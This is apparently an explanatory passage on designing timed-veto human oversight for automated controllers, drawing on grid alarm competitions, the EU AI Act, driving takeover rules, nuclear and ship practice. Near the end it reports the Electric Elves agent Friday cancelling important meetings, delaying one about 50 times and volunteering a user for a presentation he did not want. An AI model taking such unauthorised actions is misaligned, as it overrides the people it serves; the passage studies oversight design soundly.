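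The override command has to travel from the operator to the controller. If the link between them fails at 02:05, the controller receives nothing before the deadline and cannot distinguish an operator who consented by staying silent from one whose objection was lost. Under a timed veto, the controller should therefore act only if the link was working throughout the window, and it should check for an override immediately before acting. The operator also needs a reply to the override, either "cancelled" or "too late, the water is already warming".

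Conditions can change during the 10 minutes. If a pump fails at 02:06, the reasons in the notice no longer hold, and the controller should withdraw the proposal rather than act on an old forecast. Any larger or riskier version of the proposal needs a new notice and a full new window.

### Kinds of override

*Cancel* is the simplest command. The water stays at 7 °C and the controller drops the proposal.

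*Modify* replaces the proposal with the operator's version, such as 8.5 °C. LangChain, a toolkit for building software agents, already lets the user approve, reject or edit an action, according to Wang and colleagues. Other products let users attach comments to a plan. The plant's enforcement layer should check the operator's figure as well as the controller's, since a tired person can type 85 instead of 8.5.

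*Postpone* keeps the proposal but moves it to a later time, perhaps the day shift. The weather and load may be different by then, so the controller should recalculate and send another notice. Postponing a power station's start-up by an hour can also amount to cancelling it, because some actions take a long time to prepare. According to Marot and colleagues' 2020 paper on grid assistants, power stations may need hours to start, whereas rerouting power by switching lines is quick.

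*Stop everything* covers actions already under way and those still waiting. It should bring the equipment to a safe state, which may not mean switching it off. In the cooling plant, cutting power to the pumps would stop the controller's change but overheat the computers. A safer stop would return the setpoint gradually to 7 °C and leave the pumps running.

*Take manual control* makes the operator responsible for every setting from then on. The controller must stop sending commands and withdraw every pending notice. If it only pauses, the waiting period for an old proposal could end at 02:10, and the setpoint would change while the operator is adjusting it by hand.

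The last two commands need to work at any time, including when no notice is open. They also need a path to the equipment that bypasses the controller, for the same reason the limits do.

### After an override

A cancelled proposal can come back. Suppose the controller proposes 9 °C again every half hour, and the operator notices and refuses 95% of the proposals in time. Over 12 proposals, the chance that at least one goes through is

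1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

if the misses are independent. A controller with no intention of wearing anyone down would get its way on almost half of such nights, simply because the operator must succeed every time and the controller needs only one miss.

One solution is to let a refusal stand until a set time or until conditions change by a stated amount. The refusal must also cover close variants, or the controller could propose 8.9 °C next. A permanent block would go too far, since 9 °C might be a sensible setting the following week. A reasonable compromise is to require approval for any repeat within the same shift. The controller can then present new evidence, but the change no longer takes effect just because nobody objects.

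Some approval systems let users make an approval permanent. The most common extra option Wang and colleagues found is "always allow", which stops the agent from asking about the same kind of action again. Each click widens the agent's authority, and few products make it easy to narrow it again. A plant operator who clicked "always allow" on a move to 9 °C would in effect have widened the margin from 1 °C to 2 °C.

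Handing control back after manual operation needs a deliberate command. If the controller resumed automatically after ten minutes of inactivity, it might change the setpoint while the operator still believed that nothing else would. Before the handover, the operator needs to see the current setting, the baseline that will apply and what the controller would do next. For example, if the operator has manually lowered the water to 6 °C but the baseline is still 7 °C, the controller may immediately warm the water again without exceeding its margin. The operator should therefore confirm which setting is the baseline, and the controller should start from the current temperature without a jump.

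Standards bodies treat this transfer of control as something to test. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on controlling AI systems. The specification emphasises the ability to observe the system, transfer of control, the system's reaction to uncertainty, and verification that people can control it.

### A limited supply of notices

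An operator who needs 3 minutes to judge a notice can handle 20 an hour with no other work. A controller that sends 30 an hour exceeds that capacity, however good each notice is. The number of notices is therefore as much a design limit as the margin. Grid control rooms already have this problem. Marot and colleagues' 2020 paper describes staff watching dozens of screens under a "supervise everything" approach that gives them a lot of information but little guidance on what to do.

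In 2021 the French grid operator RTE and its partners included a limit on alarms in a competition. Marot and colleagues report that the competition attracted 100 participants. The participants' software agents ran a simulated electricity grid through 24 separate weeks, deciding every five minutes whether to switch lines, reconfigure substations or change power production. A simulated opponent disconnected one line about once a day, for 2 to 8 hours. An overloaded line would eventually disconnect itself, which could overload its neighbours and cause a blackout. The week ended in failure if any customers lost power.

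The agents also had to warn an operator before they failed and identify which of three regions was affected. An "attention budget" stood in for a real operator. Each alarm used 1 unit of the budget, which recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in quick succession but then had to wait 16 hours to send another.

The organisers wanted a warning 35 minutes before a failure, to leave time for a proper study of the problem. They ignored alarms in the last 10 minutes as too late and alarms more than an hour ahead as too vague. For a valid alarm sent ℓ minutes before the failure, the published score is

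S = 100 × (1 − |35 − ℓ| / 25) × F

where F is 1 for the correct region and 0.67 for a wrong one. A warning 45 minutes ahead that names the correct region would earn 60 points. Finishing the week without a blackout earned the full 100, and a blackout without a valid warning cost 200. This alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

| | xd_silly (winner) | SupremaciaChina (second) |
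|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed, out of 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Failures with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget available | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Share of time unable to send an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

The two best agents gave a valid warning before about half their failures, and the fifth-placed agent had a negative alarm score. In six of the seven failures without a valid warning, the best-timed alarm came only 10 minutes before the failure, often because an attack on an important line had caused a rapid collapse. In the seventh, SupremaciaChina sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure and had no budget left for another. The winner faced the same week but saved its budget, kept the grid running until the last two hours, and sent an alarm 20 minutes before the grid failed.

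The agents were worse at identifying where the trouble was. Their individual scores don't match the printed formula but do match a version in which the timing error |35 − ℓ| / 25 is squared. If the organisers used that version, eight of the nine valid warnings named the wrong region. Marot and colleagues also judge that the agents were not selective enough about region, and conclude that neither agent was trustworthy yet.

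The winner did better partly because of when it raised alarms. It searched up to four steps ahead for a sequence of actions that would clear an overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted more readily to overloads and used its budget faster.

Marot and colleagues then tested a simple alarm rule on two other agents over 24 month-long scenarios. The rule sent an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave successful warnings in 14 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for an agent that tried to fix problems. It wasted alarms on overloads the more capable agent was about to solve, because it couldn't distinguish them from the rest. Adding a forecast of what would happen if another line failed raised the figures to 21 and 13. When an agent solves the easy problems itself, the remaining ones are harder to predict.

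The competition measured how well software can ration its warnings, and the organisers chose the allowance and the 35 minutes themselves instead of measuring them in a control room. The agents also kept operating after their allowance ran out, and a timed veto shouldn't copy that. If the cooling controller has used up its notices for the night, it should stay inside its 1 °C margin, because nobody would have a chance to veto a larger change made without notice. Warnings of a failure already under way need a separate reserve.

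Software agents reduce interruptions by changing what each approval covers. In Wang and colleagues' survey, an approval usually covers one command or one use of a tool. Some products ask once for a whole plan or session. Others let the agent act freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and ask only when it needs to go outside. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the prompts in its coding agent by 84%. Like a margin, a sandbox lets the agent act without asking within set limits, so the safety of having fewer prompts depends on those limits.

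The research system RTBAS requires user approval only for actions that it estimates to be risky. In controlled experiments, it prevented all the targeted attacks with a 2% loss of usefulness. Wang and colleagues say that no product has adopted this kind of screening, although they also list Cursor, a code editor, among the systems that require approval only above a risk threshold. Their survey lists no response option in which the agent proceeds after a countdown unless the user objects. These products usually either require approval or let the agent act without it.

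### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in the necessary measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the organisation using the system to put in place, or do both.

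As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

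Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it sets no waiting period. A system that acts at once could satisfy it if people can interrupt or reverse the action in time. Sharma and Pursiainen read the Act as permitting fully automated operation, provided that the design lets people oversee it. A timed veto is therefore one way to meet the requirement, but it doesn't guarantee compliance. If the veto window regularly closes before anyone can read the notice, it would be hard to argue that people can oversee the system effectively.

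The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. There is an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

These duties don't apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include certain safety components in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems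 intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 14 does not apply directly.

The cooling controller may not fall under Article 14 at all. Under the amended wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety always is. A controller that only saves electricity in an office would probably be outside the high-risk rules. The rules could apply to a controller in a data centre that counts as critical digital infrastructure, if a cooling failure would put people at risk.

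## How much time the operator needs and how much there is

Article 14 leaves the length of the override window to the designer. The window must be long enough for the operator to respond and short enough to end before harm develops. In some plants, harm develops faster than operators can respond, so no window length works.

### The time budget

Suppose a pump fails at the cooling plant, and the computers will suffer damage in 20 minutes unless another chiller takes over. The controller proposes to start the standby chiller, which is outside its margin and therefore needs a notice. The notice takes half a minute to appear on the operator's screen, and the chiller takes 6 minutes to deliver cold water. All of this has to fit into the time to harm:

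d + T + a ≤ H

Here d is the notice delay, T is the override window counted from the moment the notice appears, a is the time needed to carry out the action, and H is the time to harm counted from the moment the controller sends the notice. For the failed pump,

T ≤ 20 − 0.5 − 6 = 13.5 minutes

The longest window that still gets the chiller running in time if nobody answers is 13.5 minutes. The shortest useful window depends on how long the operator takes to see the notice, judge it and send an override to the controller. If 95% of responses arrive within 9 minutes, any window from 9 to 13.5 minutes satisfies both limits. If it takes 16 minutes for 95% to arrive, no window can satisfy both.

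H starts when the controller sends the notice, which may be well after the fault. If the controller takes 2 minutes to recognise the failed pump, only 18 of the 20 minutes remain, and the longest window falls to 11.5 minutes. The 20 minutes is also an estimate, and a plan that allows for a slow operator should also allow for faster overheating than average. If the computers might overheat in 15 minutes, the limit is 8.5 minutes, and even the faster operator does not have enough time.

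The inequality also assumes that the proposed action will be carried out. If an operator rejects the standby chiller 12 minutes into the window, 7.5 minutes remain before the damage. If the alternative is to move the computing work to another building, which takes 10 minutes, the refusal came too late. To leave enough time for an alternative after a refusal, a designer should set a to the time the slowest likely alternative takes, which here reduces the window to 9.5 minutes.

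### Why the average response is a poor guide

Response times usually have a long tail, meaning that most people answer fairly quickly and a few take several times as long. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Suppose half the plant's responses arrive within 4 minutes and 95% within 9. The average is then about 4.5 minutes, and the share of late responses depends on the window as follows.

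| Window | Responses that arrive too late |
|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes (the average) | 40% |
| 6 minutes | 21% |
| 9 minutes | 5% |
| 13.5 minutes | 0.7% |

If the window were set at the operator's average response time, two in five objections would arrive too late. Extending it from 9 to 13.5 minutes reduces late responses from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 150, but leaves no margin for error in the estimate of H.

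Occasional slow responses can be invisible in an operator's average response time. If one operator always answers in 6 minutes, and another answers 90% of notices in 4 minutes and the other 10% in 24 minutes, both average 6 minutes. With a 9-minute window, the first never misses a notice and the second misses 10% of them.

Operators also tend to respond more slowly when something is already wrong. They may be out inspecting a pump, dealing with another alarm, or asleep at 03:00. A 95th-percentile response time measured on quiet weekday mornings is therefore probably too low for a night when half the plant has lost power, which is when a bad proposal would do the most damage.

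### When the operator doesn't fit

The plant whose operators need 16 minutes could fix the shortfall in several ways. Keeping the standby chiller warm might cut its start from 6 minutes to 3, which would raise the limit to 16.5 minutes, just enough. A vibration sensor on the pump might give warning before it fails, which would lengthen H. The controller could also delay the damage with an action inside its margin. If lowering the water temperature by 1 °C on the remaining chillers delayed the damage by 5 minutes, the limit would rise to 18.5 minutes. Or the plant could shorten the response by calling the operator's phone or adding a second person to the night shift.

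If none of these is enough, the designer must either give the system permission in advance to start the chiller at once or change the plant so that a failed pump is less urgent. A 13.5-minute window would still let a quick operator veto the start, which may be worth having, but nobody should count it as protection in a safety case.

Many proposals can be delayed without harm. When the controller proposes 9 °C on a cool night to save 60 kWh by 06:00, waiting only wastes electricity. The saving averages about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour a minute from 02:10, so a 30-minute window would use about 5 kWh more than the 10-minute one, a small loss for giving a tired operator three times as long. A single window for the whole plant is likely to be too long for the failed pump or needlessly short for the energy saving.

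The same command can belong to either kind. Starting an extra chiller may only affect efficiency on a cool night, but it may prevent overheating on a hot afternoon. The controller therefore has to calculate H from current conditions each time instead of looking it up in a fixed list of commands.

### Takeover times in automated driving

The largest body of measurements comes from cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Taking over is harder than vetoing an action, because the driver has to resume driving rather than just refuse something. The stages are similar, though, since the driver has to notice the request, look, understand and act.

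Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they had a device in their hands or were looking away from the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only as a light. Conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, so conditions that slow the typical driver delay slow drivers even more.

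The 2.7 seconds is hard to use because it partly reflects the urgency of the experiments, which left drivers no choice but to respond quickly. In *Take Over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), drivers in a simulator had either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with less time acted sooner but generally made worse decisions. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) removed the emergency and let 26 drivers take over when they felt ready. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of roughly 4.5 seconds for drivers who had only been watching the road and 6 for those who had been reading. A 10-second window would have been enough for most of these drivers, but the slowest took about 16 seconds longer than that.

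Touching the controls is also a poor sign that a driver understands the traffic. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2018), in *Transitioning to Manual Driving Requires Additional Time After Automation Deactivation*, timed each stage of the takeover in a simulator. Among heavily distracted drivers, 90% had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation after 7 to 8. The same share had looked at the mirror and the speedometer only after 12 to 15 seconds. A designer who used the switch-off time as the response time would make the window about 5 seconds too short for a driver who needs to know whether the next lane is free.

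These results come mostly from simulators, where people knew they were in an experiment and that something would probably happen. Someone on their fortieth uneventful commute may well be slower. The measured times therefore matter less to a plant designer than the method, which is to measure the time taken to understand the situation separately from the time to the first button press, and to report the slow end of the range.

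### The 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) contains the best-known fixed window in driving. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a motorway lane without further driver input. The regulation has applied since January 2021 (United Nations, 2020) and first limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes during an emergency stop.

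When the system can't continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. The demand must come early enough to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and the warning must become stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before doing so, but may start immediately if the car or the system has a severe failure.

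The 10 seconds are therefore a minimum wait, which protects the driver from being given too little time. The driver does not have to be ready by then, and the car can wait longer if that is safe. The default also differs from that of a timed veto. If the driver does not respond, the car moves towards a safe state, so a driver who needs 15 seconds usually causes an unwanted stop rather than an unchecked action. This makes a fairly short window easier to defend, although a stationary car on a motorway is still a risk.

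For events the system knows about in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the regulation sets the whole time budget. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if nobody takes over. If the car holds 130 km/h for the 10 seconds between the demand and the start of braking, it covers 361 metres. Braking at 4 m/s², the hardest the manoeuvre is meant to brake, takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The latest demand is therefore about 524 metres and 19 seconds before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres are enough.

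When an event is unplanned, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, which the regulation defines as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid, the car must brake or swerve by itself without waiting for the driver. The driver may therefore have a long time to take over, a short time or none, depending on how soon harm would occur.

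A 10-second window is useful only if the driver can use it, so the system must keep checking. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also find at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it cannot, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. Someone who falls asleep could therefore travel for 45 seconds before the demand and 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the automation would drive the car about 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds.

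Under the regulation, taking hold of the wheel during a transition demand ends automated driving only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because the driver is looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. (A driver can also take over by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.) Checking attention is better than relying on the hands alone, but the test may pass someone who does not yet know what is in the next lane. In the simulator, looking at the road is one of the first things drivers do, several seconds before they check the mirror.

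### The new UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum approved a broader set of rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, Regulation No. 185, isn't yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a proposal under which Regulation 157 would not apply to a lane keeping system approved under the new rules, so the old and new rules would coexist.

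According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells automotive security products, the new framework separates driving features that need a *fallback user*, a person ready to take over, from those that don't. For features that need one, the system must check that the user is ready before it hands over control, and must bring the vehicle to a safe condition if the user fails to respond. Unlike Regulation 157, the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring after sale than on strict pass or fail criteria, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A manufacturer would then have to argue that it gives its own users enough time to take over. Depending on how closely the authorities examine the evidence, this could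 produce better time windows than a single number for every car, or windows that are merely more convenient for manufacturers.

Some governments already want the text to be clearer about time. Proposals of September 2026 from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would stop an advance warning from counting as the start of the handover. Without that change, an early warning might start the time allowed for the handover. The proposals would also require the car to fall back to a safe condition if the user is not "suitably engaged" when the time runs out, and to skip the handover if there was never enough time for it. The user would have to be physically able to operate the controls and to have shown an appropriate response, so the test would depend somewhat less on contact and more on understanding.

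### Nuclear plants and process alarms

Nuclear regulators measure operator response in minutes and assume it will be slow. *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2014), the British regulator's guidance, expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. Operators may do something useful in the first half hour, but the plant's safety must not depend on it. Hurried diagnosis is considered unreliable because a crew facing dozens of simultaneous alarms may take a long time to work out what has failed, and a wrong action can be worse than none.

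When an action remains manual, the analyst has to show that the crew can finish it in time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007), in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire*, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it within the time available. To call it reliable, the analyst must also show that there is spare time for conditions a demonstration leaves out, such as smoke, a slower crew or a fault that develops faster than expected. A walk-through in which one good crew finishes with seconds left would establish feasibility at most. The spare time serves the same purpose as the 95th percentile in the cooling plant.

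Handing over control can take too long or go wrong. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, count the transfer of control between machine and human among the main barriers to safe automation. Their list of unsafe transfers includes a request for help that comes after the critical phase has begun, a human who takes over before understanding the state of the plant, and a takeover that nobody completes. The last of these happened at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, when the switch of the control rods from automatic to manual was incomplete and power rose excessively within about 40 seconds. Rules about half-hour windows don't help on that timescale, so protection against such a rise has to be automatic.

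Mascherona and colleagues want designers to identify the causes of a bad transfer, apply known good practice to them, and then add safety margins for the causes they miss. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify the margin in seconds or minutes, so that still has to come from measurements at the plant or in a simulator.

Refineries and chemical plants use a more flexible rule. The International Society of Automation (2016), in its alarm standard ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, reserves the word "alarm" for a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. For each alarm, engineers work out how long after the signal the operator can still act to prevent the consequence. There is no universal figure, because a slowly filling tank allows much more time than a runaway reaction. An event that nobody can respond to in time should have automatic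 protection instead of an alarm.

Engineers can choose when an alarm sounds, but not how long a pump failure takes to cause harm. Suppose a tank fills by 2 percentage points a minute, the operator needs 8 minutes to respond and the inlet valve takes 2 minutes to close. The alarm must then sound at 80% or below. If the slowest operators need 12 minutes, it must sound at 72% or below. But if the tank often reaches 75% in normal use, an alarm at 72% will sound several times a day when nothing is wrong, and operators will learn to ignore it. Beyond some point, setting the alarm earlier therefore makes operators respond more slowly.

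The same standard also sets a benchmark for a manageable alarm load, which is about one alarm every 10 minutes per operator, averaged over a long period. A response time calculated for one alarm is wrong if five others arrive with it, and alarms often arrive together during an upset because one fault disturbs many measurements.

### Operational envelopes for ships

In *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, Fjørtoft and Rødseth turn the comparison between available and needed time into a design method for ships with little or no crew. The *operational envelope* lists each condition a ship is designed to handle as a pair of a state and an event, such as sailing in poor visibility when another vessel crosses ahead. Each pair belongs to the automation or to a human, on board or in a remote control centre. Outside the envelope there are only fallback procedures, such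 as a full stop.

The method uses two times. The *maximum response time*, T_MR, runs from the automation's warning until the operator can give the correct response, and includes the time it takes to reach the controls and understand the situation. The *response deadline*, T_DL, is the shortest time from the detection of a possible problem until the automation has to start a fallback procedure. The ship can avoid the fallback only if

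T_MR ≤ T_DL

Fjørtoft and Rødseth define levels of autonomy by the first of these times. Their figures come from experience in conventional shipping and are only indicative.

| Operator | Maximum response time |
|---|---|
| Directly in control | 0 |
| Supervising the automation | 10 seconds |
| At the control position, doing other work | 2 minutes |
| In a remote control centre | 2 minutes |
| Elsewhere, possibly asleep | 10 minutes |
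| None | Duration of the voyage |

To find the deadline, the designer follows every sequence of states that could lead from the present one to a fallback, adds up the shortest time that each sequence could take, and keeps the smallest total:

T_DL = min over p of (t₁ + t₂ + …)

where p is one such sequence and the t's are the times between its states. For example, a ship on a clear course might have 9 minutes if another vessel gradually turns towards it, but only 7 if fog comes down first. The deadline is 7 minutes. An officer in the control centre meets it easily, and one who is asleep on board may not. If the ship enters narrower waters and the deadline falls to 90 seconds, even the control centre is too slow, and someone has to be supervising already. The ship's plan can schedule that before departure. Most designs for a timed veto lack this step, since they set the window once and then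 hope that the right person is near the screen.

The calculation fails when nobody knows whether the software can solve a problem by itself. The software might find a safe route in 10 seconds, or search for 5 minutes and fail, and the deadline depends on which happens. Fjørtoft and Rødseth propose *constrained autonomy*, in which either the software gets a fixed time to find a solution before it must alert the operator, or the operator handles the situation from the start. This reduces autonomy somewhat, because the software will occasionally alert the operator just before it would have succeeded. But every state has a known deadline, and engineers can test the automation against a definite list of situations.

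The method depends on accurate time estimates, and the 2 minutes for a control centre are doubtful when one person watches several ships. In the European research project MUNIN, each operator was to monitor six unmanned vessels. If two of them call at once and each needs 2 minutes, the operator may take up to 4 minutes to deal with the second. Storms and busy straits make simultaneous calls more likely than they would be by chance. Fjørtoft and Rødseth propose that each ship send only an overall status and any abnormal readings, which helps a little because the operator can go straight to the cause. They presented the method and this proposal as work in progress, still to be tested in ship projects.

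### Acting at the last safe moment

Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft leaves the pilot in control for as long as there is time to act, then takes over. Atkins (2009), in *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, argues more generally that the human should remain the ultimate authority until the risk becomes grave. The automation then takes over only to restore a safe state. It must keep predicting the risk, have an escape ready, warn the operator if there is time, and act just before the risk crosses the threshold. One of Atkins's two case studies is controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.

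The US Air Force began installing such a system in its F-16s in 2014. The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It intervenes only when that path is about to touch a buffer above the terrain, flying the manoeuvre and then returning control to the pilot.

This fixes a and H in the time budget by calculation and gives the pilot the remaining time. Suppose an aircraft is 1,200 metres above the ground and losing 150 metres a second. If the recovery would use 700 metres and the buffer is 50, the system can wait 3 seconds. A pilot who has not acted by then probably can't. Some have lost consciousness in a tight turn, and others are disoriented or looking at a target and don't know that they are about to crash. A longer window or a louder warning would not help an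 unconscious pilot.

Waiting until the last moment also gives pilots less reason to switch the system off. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that intervened 10 seconds early would interrupt ordinary manoeuvres. The developers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. In testing, pilots generally did not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it came within about a second and a half of the last possible moment.

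The pilot can override the recovery while it is under way, which matters if the map is wrong or another aircraft is in the escape path. This is a form of monitoring in which the machine acts very late and the pilot doesn't have to answer any notice. It suits problems with a single well-understood escape that takes a few seconds and ends in a safe state. The cooling plant's standby chiller nearly meets those conditions. Air-defence crews may also have only seconds, but the machine there fires a missile, which nobody can recall.

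## When a system should stop waiting for an answer

Around 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California began using a team of software agents for part of its office work. The project, Electric Elves, gave each member a personal agent named Friday. Friday could reschedule a meeting when its user was running late, volunteer the user for a research presentation, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. It sent the user questions through a dialog box on the office workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone.

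Friday also had to decide when to ask its user. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a first version that learned two decision trees, or branching sets of rules, from the user's past answers. One tree chose an action, and the other chose whether to take that action or ask the user first. When Friday asked, it waited indefinitely, so colleagues were left sitting in the meeting room while somebody's agent waited for a reply. The developers therefore made Friday act by itself if the user did not answer within five minutes.

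Performance improved, but four failures followed once the agents ran around the clock.

| What Friday did | Reported cause | Did the time-out play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | It over-generalised from its training examples | No |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The limit expired and it chose wrongly | Yes |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by 5 minutes each time | It followed a learned rule that ignored the nuisance to everyone else | No |
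| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give | It over-generalised from a few examples, then acted when the limit expired | Yes |

The five-minute limit was often too short. On average, users took five minutes to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If a user who hasn't yet answered is equally likely to do so in any given minute, 63% of workstation answers would arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of handheld answers and 0.2% of answers about presentations would, so Tambe had almost no chance of refusing in time.

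### Strategies instead of a single time-out

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that give someone the decision, take it back or gain time. They write H for giving the decision to the human and A for letting the agent decide. H(5)A gives the human up to five minutes and then lets the agent decide. With H alone, the agent waits indefinitely, and with A alone, it decides without asking. D is an action that gains time, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes, so under HDHA the agent asks, postpones the meeting, asks again and then decides.

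Earlier systems mostly chose once between A and H. A calendar assistant called LookOut, for example, could act, do nothing or start a dialogue with its user, but its designers did not plan for a user who failed to reply. Longer sequences let an agent consult someone knowledgeable but often unavailable, because the agent can take the decision back. In the ship designers' "constrained autonomy", the software tries first, so the order is the opposite, A(t)H.

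The model compares strategies using four inputs. The first is the quality of each party's decision, Q_H for the human and Q_A for the agent, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An agent that is usually right can therefore have a low Q_A if it occasionally cancels an important meeting. The second is p(t), the distribution of the human's response times. The third is W(t), the total loss from having no decision until time t, such as the time colleagues waste waiting in a meeting room. The fourth is the effect of any action taken to gain time, along with the loss that action causes.

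For a limit of T minutes, the expected utility of H(T)A is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t)·[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T)·[Q_A(T) − W(T)]

where S(T) is the probability that the human is still silent at T. The integral covers every case in which the human answers in time. For each possible moment t, it takes the quality of the human's decision, subtracts the cost of waiting until then, and weights the result by the chance of an answer at that moment. The second part covers the cases with no answer. The agent then makes its own decision, after the team has already paid for T minutes of waiting. The model assumes that the agent can decide instantly.

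Suppose the human's decision is worth 100 points and the agent's 50, each minute of waiting subtracts 5 points, and the human takes 5 minutes on average to answer. With a five-minute limit, answers that arrive in time contribute 56.6 points to the expected value, and the agent's decisions after the limit contribute 9.2, for a total of 65.8. Acting at once would give 50, so asking is worthwhile even though more than a third of the questions go unanswered.

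### The stopping rule

The best limit is the one at which extending it a little further neither gains nor loses anything. Scerri and colleagues note that one can find it by differentiating the expected utility and setting the result to zero. If both decision qualities stay constant over time, the derivative is

EU′(T) = p(T)·[Q_H − W(T)] − p(T)·[Q_A − W(T)] − S(T)·W′(T)

The first term is the extra chance of a human decision, the second is the matching loss of an agent decision, and the third is the additional cost of waiting when nobody has answered. W′(T) is the rate at which the cost is rising at T. The two W(T) terms cancel, which leaves

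EU′(T) = p(T)·(Q_H − Q_A) − S(T)·W′(T)

Now divide by S(T), and write h(T) = p(T)/S(T) for the rate at which a human who is still silent answers. It pays to keep waiting while

h(T)·(Q_H − Q_A) > W′(T)

The left side is the likely gain from waiting another minute, and the right side is the loss from that extra minute. Time already spent waiting is on neither side, so an agent that has waited 20 minutes should give up only if the likely gain from the next minute is smaller than the loss.

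The following worked examples use invented numbers. A pump has failed at the cooling plant, and the controller can either start a standby chiller or move some computing work elsewhere. The operator knows which customers would tolerate a move, so the operator's choice is worth 100 points and the controller's is worth 50, a gap of 50. An operator who has not yet answered does so at a rate of 0.2 per minute, or after 5 minutes on average. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 0.2 × 50 = 10 points per minute.

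In the first case the building is warming up and each minute does more damage than the last. The cost is W = 0.5T², so it rises at T points a minute. Waiting pays until that rate reaches 10, and the best limit is 10 minutes. By then

1 − e^(−0.2 × 10) ≈ 86%

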